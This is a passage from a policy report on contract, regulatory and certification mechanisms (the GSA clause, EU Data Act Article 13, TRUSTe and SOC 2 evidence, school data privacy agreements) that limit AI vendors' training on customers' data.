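The US government protects its own data through its contracts. Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, instructs federal agencies to include a term in AI contracts that permanently bans vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban is a default that is hard to change. The memorandum directs agencies, so a vendor has no obligation until the ban appears in its contract.

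The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has been drafting a standard clause since January 2026. The early text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), refers to the memorandum. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the version that GSA proposed in June. It would bar contractors from selling government data, using it to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a language model, or using it to guide their own marketing or strategy.

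The ban covers government data, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the definition, includes everything the government puts into the model and everything the model produces under the contract. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that a file contained no personal information.

The June version also covers the companies that supply the vendor. A firm that sells the government a chatbot may rent the underlying model from another company, whose own terms could permit training. The contractor would have to pass the relevant duties down to the model's developer and the other companies involved, or obtain their formal assurances. It would have to report any breach within 72 hours of learning of it and give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. When the contract ended, it would have to delete the data and certify the deletion in writing. A contractor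 that failed to comply could lose the contract and have to pay for taking the system out of service, up to a set percentage of the contract's value.

The clause in the March draft would also have overridden the vendor's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). An official who clicked "Agree" on those terms could not have given the data away by accident. Few private companies have the bargaining power to insist on such a clause, though some school districts get a similar result through standard contracts.

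The June version doesn't apply to a language model that is built into a common commercial product, such as a word processor, or whose role is incidental to what the agency is buying. Letson and colleagues expect contractors to test the limits of these exceptions. Adding AI to software the customer already owns is one of the main ways new data-use terms reach organisations, so the exceptions could leave a large share of ordinary office use uncovered.

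PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several changes in the June version of the clause but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it and may have no contract with them. PSC also asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. According to Parker Poe (2026), GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a quicker deviation from its purchasing rules, or both. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026, so it has no record of enforcement.

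### Article 13 of the EU Data Act

The broadest rule for business customers is Article 13 of the European Union's Data Act. Under it, an unfair term on data access or use doesn't bind a business if another business imposed it unilaterally. The parties can't contract out of this. The rule covers all kinds of data, and *The EU Data Act’s Unfair Terms Rules*, an overview by the law firm Maples, notes that it applies across sectors, even when data is not the main subject of the contract.

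The law presumes a term unfair if it lets the party imposing it use the other party's data in a way that significantly harms that party's legitimate interests, particularly if the data is commercially sensitive or protected by trade secrets or intellectual property. This closely matches the case of Brown's hypothetical manufacturer, whose failure records could train its rivals' software. The vendor would then have to show that its clause was fair.

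An adopter that reads nothing doesn't get this protection, though, because it covers only "imposed" terms, meaning those the customer tried to negotiate and failed to influence. The Act's introductory text states that a term is not imposed if one business supplies it and the other simply accepts it. *Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, draws the same conclusion. In a dispute, the vendor has to prove that it didn't impose the term, but having a record of the customer's click and no record of an objection would help it do so.

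The consultancy that clicks "Agree" therefore gets no protection from Article 13, while a company whose lawyer objects and is refused may escape the clause. That is an odd result for a rule meant to help weaker businesses. It probably reflects a wish to leave ordinary commercial bargains alone, since the legislators stressed freedom of contract in the introductory text and expected the great majority of one-sided terms to survive.

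A small firm may be able to get around the problem easily by sending every new vendor the same short email before signing, asking it to remove any right to train on the firm's data, and keeping the refusals. The German regulator counts a request to change a term as an attempt to negotiate, whether or not the other side is willing to discuss it. An AI tool could find the relevant clause and draft the request. No court seems to have decided whether a routine email is enough, and this approach would be harder to use when a vendor changes its terms mid-contract.

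Such a case would also be hard to win, because a term is unfair only if it grossly departs from good commercial practice. TermScout's figures suggest that broad data-use terms are common, so a vendor could argue that its clause is normal. The customer could reply that common practice isn't necessarily good practice. Article 13 also excludes terms that define the main subject of the contract and disputes about whether the price is adequate for the data supplied. A free service that openly takes data as payment might rely on this exclusion.

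If a term is unfair, none of it binds the customer, and the rest of the contract normally stays in force. The German regulator notes that a court generally can't narrow the term to make it acceptable, which gives vendors a reason not to overreach. National authorities can also investigate complaints and impose penalties under the Act. But so far the rule applies only to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025. Older contracts that run indefinitely, or until at least January 2034, come under it in September 2027. There seems to be no published ruling on an AI training clause yet.

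German contract law is more protective. Its limits on standard terms also cover contracts between businesses, and a firm can rely on them even if it clicked to accept the terms without asking for a change. These limits apply only if German law governs the contract, however, and a foreign vendor's terms may well choose another law.

### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each of the four rules covers situations where a vendor could claim to be outside it. It assumes that the rule otherwise applies to the customer and, for Article 13, that the customer tried to negotiate.

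| | GDPR Article 28 | HIPAA | Proposed GSA clause | Data Act Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Not covered if truly anonymous | Not covered once it meets the legal standard | Probably covered | Covered |
| Usage metadata | Covered if it relates to an identifiable person | Covered if it identifies a patient | Unclear | Probably covered, if it counts as the customer's data |
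| Trade secrets without personal data | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee's personal account | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

De-identified data falls outside the privacy laws but keeps most of its commercial value. Brown points to a proposed sale of an airline's de-identified records, which a linked news report identifies as Google buying Spirit Airlines' business data for $10 million. The records reportedly include years of internal communications, and the buyer has said they could be useful for training AI. Unlike the airline, a customer whose vendor removes the names from its records and then trains on them neither knows about the use nor gets paid for it.

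It is hard to decide which metadata belongs to the customer. National Law Review advises customers to use the contract to separate their content and business records from usage data. That is sensible for login times and error logs, but it works less well for Atlassian's "common patterns", which count as metadata even though they come from what people type. Under the GDPR, a record of one employee's searches is personal data, but a list of popular phrases from thousands of customers may not be. If a legislature banned training on "customer content" without defining the term, vendors would probably use more metadata.

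A privacy law can't protect all of a company's trade secrets, because they don't always involve personal data. Some of a company's most valuable knowledge may lie in how it organises its records. Brown gives the example of a manufacturer's own scheme for classifying faults and their causes, which reflects years of experience and names nobody. Of the four rules, only Article 13 gives a private company a direct claim over such material.

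These rules do little to protect data that staff enter into personal accounts, because the employer has no contract with the vendor for those accounts. The GDPR still applies to the vendor as a controller, but the employer can't give the vendor instructions and may itself have broken the law by letting clients' data out. A prohibition by the employer is more useful here. Brown recalls that IBM restricted its employees' use of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2012 because it feared that sensitive information would reach Apple. An employer can also buy a business account, so that staff have less reason to use their own.

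### What a ban on training would cost

The obvious drawback of restricting training on customer data is worse software. Venable notes that a vendor can provide AI without training on what customers type, but that such a model doesn't improve with use. The loss would vary by vendor. A large developer can train on its own staff's work, buy data or pay people to create it. A small vendor of scheduling software for dental clinics has no comparable workforce, and the only good examples of dental scheduling may be in its customers' accounts.

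Private models reduce this loss without passing one customer's knowledge to its competitors. Venable adds that the customer may miss the broader improvements of a shared model, and that a private version may cost more. Small customers would gain the least from a private model because they have less training data, and they would notice any extra cost the most.

A ban could also raise prices because vendors would lose the right to train on customer data. The vendor in the earlier example earns $100 a year from each customer. If the right to train is worth $5 per customer and the vendor passes on the whole loss, the price rises by 5%. If the right is worth $50, the price rises by 50%, and a small firm might reasonably prefer to contribute its data. Nobody outside the vendors knows the real figure, so confident predictions in either direction deserve some suspicion.

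The overdraft market shows how some customers can subsidise others. Willis reports that the 14% of customers who overdrew most often paid over 90% of the fees, which covered much of the cost of "free" accounts for everyone else. Banks argued that limiting the fees would hurt customers who paid nothing. AI vendors with plan tiers may similarly use some customers' data to benefit others. At GitHub, for example, individual subscribers' work can be used to improve the product for Business and Enterprise customers, whose own work is exempt. A ban on this use might disadvantage small customers in some way, but it would also stop larger customers from benefiting from small customers' work without contributing their own.

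Some customers would gladly let vendors train on their data. A manufacturer with two years of failure records could learn far more from a shared model than it gives away, while Brown's manufacturer, with twenty years of records, would mostly be helping its rivals. A mandatory ban protects the second company but deprives the first of that benefit. This is the best objection to banning all training on business data, and it favours a costly default for data that the company has the right to trade. The objection is much weaker for clients' files and patients' records, because the people who would be harmed haven't agreed to the exchange.

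A costly default would need careful rules about price. If vendors must treat customers who refuse the same as those who agree, as the overdraft rule required of banks, customers have no reason to share data and the willing manufacturer loses its bargain. If vendors may offer a discount, they can raise the standard price first and then present the old price as a reward for sharing data. A regulator could require vendors to show the discount separately and let customers on every plan refuse. Atlassian's Premium customers could then withhold their metadata without buying Enterprise, though Atlassian might charge them more for doing so.

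## Certification and standard contracts in place of disclosure

Legislatures and large public buyers have written rules on the use of patients' records, personal data and government files, but a small firm with ordinary business data often has no similar rules to rely on. It can still benefit when someone else checks a vendor or its terms. In certification, a third party checks a vendor or product against a published standard and announces whether it passed. A standard contract works in much the same way, because one buyer's lawyers settle the terms with a vendor and other buyers then sign the same text.

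Certification could save a lot of time. The firm in the earlier example would need at least 130 hours to read the terms of its 100 services, so 1,000 firms using the same services would need at least 130,000 hours. If an expert spent 20 hours reviewing each service, the reviews would take 2,000 hours in total, and each firm would only have to look for a certification mark.

A buyer can rely on the mark only if the standard covers whether the vendor trains shared models on customers' data. The certifier must also be independent enough to refuse a vendor, and must recheck vendors regularly because their terms and systems change. A vendor that stops meeting the standard must lose at least its certificate. The best-known privacy certificate of the early internet had trouble with all of these requirements.

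### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about their privacy. Microsoft and eBay used it, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman took roughly the half-million most visited websites, according to a large American internet provider, and compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software typed a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams and excessive pop-ups. He made the same comparison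 for BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau.

| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

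TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The good result for BBBOnLine is less certain. It had three bad sites, when about seven would have matched the average, and that difference could easily be chance.

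Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, in which the people keenest to accept an offer are those the person making it least wants. A site with bad practices has a lot to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe made that easy by relying mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, where a single sign-up brought 485 emails a week. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money when it refused one. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had handled since January 2003.

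The membership also got worse over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ones to old member lists. The trend therefore reflects who joined and left, not how individual sites changed. It fits his explanation that the seal survived because well-known early members gave it a reputation that later members could exploit.

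TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither figure shows that the sites it certified were better than sites that never applied. A stronger objection is that Edelman judged TRUSTe's members by someone else's standard. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict software downloads or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could flood its users with messages and still comply. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users see a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He is probably right, and if so, a certificate can mislead users even when the certifier applies its own standard correctly.

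TRUSTe did not always apply its standard. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that the company had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of its members between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, said it had reviewed members in a majority of cases, and agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. Edelman's figures end just as the period of missed reviews begins, so the missed reviews can't explain most of what he found.

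### Certificates for children's apps

Later tests of children's apps found a pattern similar to that of the weak certifier from twenty years ago, so that certifier may not be an exception. Under COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, the FTC approves private certifiers through its Safe Harbor scheme. *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* (Nazerian, 2018) reports a study that compared 237 certified apps with a larger group of uncertified ones and found little difference between them.

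Internet Safety Labs (2023), a non-profit that tests what apps do with data, examined apps that American schools use. It gave its worst rating, "Do Not Use", to 73.8% of apps with a Safe Harbor certificate, compared with 56.1% of apps with neither a certificate nor a privacy promise. But none of the certified apps had retargeting ads, which follow people around the internet based on what they have looked at, compared with 12.1% of the others.

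Only 61 apps had a Safe Harbor certificate, so the percentages for that group are imprecise. Results also varied by certifier. THE Journal's *Majority of School Apps Advertising to Kids Even In SOPIPA States* (2023) reports that apps certified under a different scheme, 1EdTech, had the best safety results and no ads, but 40% of them were still rated "Do Not Use".

Internet Safety Labs concluded that apps with any certificate or promise were safer overall, though the advantage looks small in the figures from its testimony to Vermont's legislature (LeVasseur, 2026). The "Do Not Use" rate was 51.5% for these apps and 56.1% for the rest, but the testers could not test 29.9% of the first group and 24.8% of the second. Among the apps they did test, the rates were about 73% and 75%. The difference in advertising was clearer, with ads in 7.9% of the apps that had a certificate or promise and 18.6%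 of the rest.

### What current certificates cover

Business software vendors often display several certificates on a "trust" page, and an office manager could reasonably assume that one of them covers the use of customer data for AI training. The table shows what the main schemes check.

| Certificate | What the checker examines | Could a vendor pass while training on customers' data? |
|---|---|---|
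| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, other areas such as privacy | Yes, if its own commitments allow training |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI and its risks | Yes, if it manages the training as the standard requires |
| FedRAMP | Security of cloud services that US agencies use | Probably, since the scheme concerns security |
| GDPR certification | Whether particular uses of personal data comply with the GDPR | Yes, for non-personal data, for uses outside the certificate, or with a lawful basis |
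| Fairly Trained | Whether the developer had permission to use its training data | Yes, if the customer's contract counts as permission |

SOC 2 is the one American customers ask for most. People often call it a certificate, but it is strictly an accountant's report. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), from the American accountants' professional body, provides criteria for judging controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides which of the others to add. The accounting firm Crowe observes that, of the five, privacy raises the most questions about whether and how it applies.

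The SOC 2 criteria do not define the controls, which leaves the details to the vendor (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). They do list "points of focus", which suggest what good controls cover. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* includes data-flow diagrams among these points, and such a diagram could show whether customers' files reach a training system. But a vendor can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023).

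Even a SOC 2 audit that covers privacy may not stop a vendor from training on its customers' data. The compliance-software company Drata explains that the privacy guidance limits the processing of personal information to what is necessary for the "identified purpose". A vendor that gives its purpose as improving AI for all its customers can train on their data and stay within that limit. SOC 2 is more useful when the contract already rules out training. An auditor examining confidentiality or privacy may then test whether the vendor's controls keep customers' files out of its models, but the buyer has to ask for the report and check what it covers.

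ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must set an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and document how it handles data, and an outside auditor checks that it does so. The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation, including whether to train on customers' files. A vendor that trains on those files and documents it carefully might have an easier audit than one that does so casually and keeps no records.

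FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services for the US government. Its checks are more demanding than those of most private schemes, and monitoring continues after approval. But a vendor can keep data secure and still train on it. As described earlier, the White House put its ban on training into agencies' contracts rather than relying on FedRAMP. Vendors also often sell the government a separate edition, so FedRAMP approval may not apply to the product that a private firm buys.

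GDPR certification comes closest to addressing whether a vendor may lawfully train on customer data, because a processor that trains on personal data without the controller's instructions breaks the law. Public authorities or accredited bodies issue these certificates for up to three years. But each certificate covers particular processing operations, so a vendor could certify its storage service and leave out its AI development. A vendor that has become a controller, with its own legal basis for training, could certify the training itself. The scheme does not cover machine data that contains no personal data.

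Fairly Trained, a non-profit launched in 2024, has the most misleading name for adopters. It certifies AI developers that had permission to train on the works they used, for example through a licence, and it mainly serves musicians, writers and artists worried about copying. Its certificate covers a model's past training data, not what a vendor will do with a new customer's files. A vendor that trained on customers' documents under a data-use term could also argue that it had a licence, though Fairly Trained might not accept a clickwrap clause as enough.

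So an organisation could choose a vendor with all five marks and still have its files used for training. An auditor could check a narrower statement, such as "we do not train shared models on customers' content on this plan", by examining the vendor's data flows and training records. Buyers would also understand it far more easily than a list of standards. The vendors with the most to gain from training would have no reason to apply for such a certification, but if enough others did, customers could suspect the rest of training on their content.

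### A contract that other buyers can join

American schools have gone furthest with standard contracts. Federal student-privacy law and many state laws require particular terms in schools' contracts with software vendors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*. Large districts had lawyers to negotiate those terms. Smaller districts had the same legal duties, but CPO Magazine reports that they often had only one or two staff responsible for everything from IT to purchasing.

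The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a non-profit group of schools, state bodies and vendors, published a National Data Privacy Agreement in 2020. One district signs it with a vendor, and the vendor also signs an attachment, Exhibit E, that offers the same terms to other districts, usually in the same state. Those districts can then join by signing Exhibit E. A vendor that signs the standard version of the agreement must also sign Exhibit E, according to *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a guide from the consortium's parent organisation, the Access 4 Learning Community.

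School districts have used standard agreements heavily. The Student Data Privacy Consortium counts more than 222,000 since 2016 and reports participating districts in 40 states. In Utah, researchers found 3,162 signed documents, of which 911 were original agreements. The other 2,251, more than two-thirds of the total, were signed by districts joining an existing agreement, so they needed no new negotiation.

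The consortium estimates that this has saved districts and vendors $111 million. The figure assumes that each of the 222,000 agreements saved each side one hour of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour. A district with two office staff would probably never have hired a lawyer, so it gained better terms rather than saving money.

The current text, Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, allows the vendor to use pupils' data only to provide the service or as the district instructs. It overrides the vendor's terms of service and privacy policy if they conflict on student data. A teacher who clicks "Agree" on a covered product therefore can't give the vendor broader rights to pupils' data. The district can end the contract if the vendor breaks the agreement.

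The protection is weaker once the vendor removes pupils' identities, because the vendor may then use the data for "research, development, and improvement" of its products, even after the agreement ends. EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, a clause-by-clause guide, confirms that the current version contains no provision on AI or model training. Using identifiable essays to train a product for other schools looks like a breach, but training on anonymised essays may well be allowed. That would depend on what "improvement" covers, as it does in ordinary software contracts.

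A district could negotiate a ban on all AI training, but other districts could join that version only if the state's alliance of districts approved the change or allowed districts to approve it themselves. Otherwise, the vendor would have to sign separately with each of them. This rule keeps the text stable, so a small district can trust it without reading it, but it also makes it hard for a well-advised district to share a better clause.

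Districts also have to keep reading after they join. A vendor can add new products or types of data by notifying the districts, and the addition binds any district that doesn't object within 30 days. An AI feature could be added this way. But every district receives the same notice, so one administrator who spots a problem can warn the others before the deadline.

### Whether school vendors keep to the agreement

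A signed contract does not ensure that a vendor complies with it. Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025), in *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, tested 100 apps for the Utah State Board of Education by recording what each one transmitted during 15 to 20 minutes of use, usually from the account of a fictional child under 13. They then compared the results with the data each vendor had declared in its agreement.

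Of 85 apps with standard agreements, 44 (52%) collected at least one type of data that the agreement did not permit. Some apps were counted more than once because the researchers tested teacher and student accounts separately. Counting each app once gives 40 of 78 (51%). Of the 44, 18 collected only one type of data that was not permitted. Eleven apps shared an unlisted type of data with another company, and 36% of apps sent data to advertising companies.

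The breaches often had fairly innocent explanations. Some vendors had filled in the form badly or updated the app after signing. Testers sometimes used the public version of an app when schools might have a safer one. Of 36 vendors, 20 said they showed no advertising, or no targeted advertising, in their student or education products.

The state board asked 50 vendors to explain a mismatch or sign a new agreement. Thirteen explained it adequately, 31 signed or promised to sign a new agreement, five did not reply, and one gave an answer the board considered insufficient. The usual remedy was therefore to bring the paperwork into line with the app, which makes the disclosure more accurate but may not reduce what the app collects. Seven vendors did change their websites, or had already done so, after questions about advertising.

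Recording an app's traffic shows what data leaves a pupil's device, but not whether the vendor then trains a model on it on its own servers. The study is good evidence that schools can't take compliance for granted, but nobody has tested whether vendors respect the limits on use, which matter most for training. Testing that would require inspecting the vendor's systems. The agreement requires a yearly security audit, which the district can ask to see, but the audit may not cover training.

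Utah has since strengthened the penalty. According to Malwarebytes' *Popular school apps may be sharing student data with advertisers* (2026), a law in force since 1 July 2026 requires schools to end a contract if the vendor doesn't fix a confirmed privacy violation after being notified.

### Contracts that deal with AI directly

In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to explicit limits on training in a 30-page agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a body linked to the American Federation of Teachers (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Microsoft may not use student, educator or customer data to train or improve AI models, apart from some safety-related data. The ban includes teachers' own work, which the consortium's agreement doesn't clearly cover. Microsoft also may not train models on usage data that doesn't identify people, but it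 may use that data to fix bugs and "improve products", and the two uses could be hard to separate in practice.

The agreement also provides for audits and legal enforcement, and gives schools control over new features. Its standards were due to apply to existing contracts from 1 November 2026, so it is too new to have a record of compliance. Microsoft is the first large AI developer to sign, and the union is negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies helped to create the academy through a $23 million partnership with the union. The terms still look stronger than the consortium's on training, but schools might prefer a body without such ties to judge whether Microsoft keeps to them.

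Procurement specialists working with the European Commission drafted the EU's model clauses for public bodies buying AI, with a fuller version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the clauses, the supplier may use the buyer's datasets only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex. This comes close to banning the supplier from training on the data for its own purposes, and there is no general exception for product improvement.

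The EU clauses save buyers from drafting their own, but buyers still have to get the supplier to accept them. A city running a tender can require bidders to accept them, but a village school that wants a cheap tool probably can't. A small district in Utah, by contrast, can join an agreement that the vendor has already signed. Nobody seems to have published a count of the contracts that use the EU clauses, or tested whether suppliers follow them.

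### Who pays the checker

Vendors pay for most certificates, including SOC 2 reports and ISO audits. iKeepSafe, which certifies school apps, also charges vendors. Keith and colleagues note that the fee gives both sides a reason to reach agreement, although they found no reason to doubt iKeepSafe's honesty. Customers bear much of the cost anyway through the price. The vendor's ability to choose the checker and switch to another matters more than who pays.

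Careful certifiers have trouble competing under this arrangement. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe and had issued only 631 privacy certificates, leaving a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for careless decisions and requiring them to publish complaints about their members. Liability would change the incentives most, since TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. It would also make certificates more expensive, and a small vendor with good practices might decide not to buy one.

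Buyers could pay the checker themselves. If inspecting a vendor cost $20,000, a thousand customers could split the bill for $20 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A public body can avoid that problem, as Utah's did, although its researchers tested only 100 of the roughly 3,000 apps in use and needed another ten months to settle the results with vendors. Trade associations could do the same for their members on a smaller scale, particularly where a few specialised vendors serve the whole trade.

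Small buyers gain the most from shared checking because they are the least able to do their own, but they need to know which plan the check covers. Seven of the vendors in the Utah study said they handled data differently in free and paid versions, and the state board's reviewer worried that schools would take a signed agreement as approval of both. A consultancy on a free plan could make the same mistake with a certificate that the vendor earned for its Enterprise product.

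Schools also have more leverage than consultancies because state law requires them to get certain contract terms, so a vendor that refuses risks losing the whole school market. A trade association could write an equally good agreement for consultancies or dental clinics, but a vendor could refuse to sign it and keep selling to members who don't ask for it.
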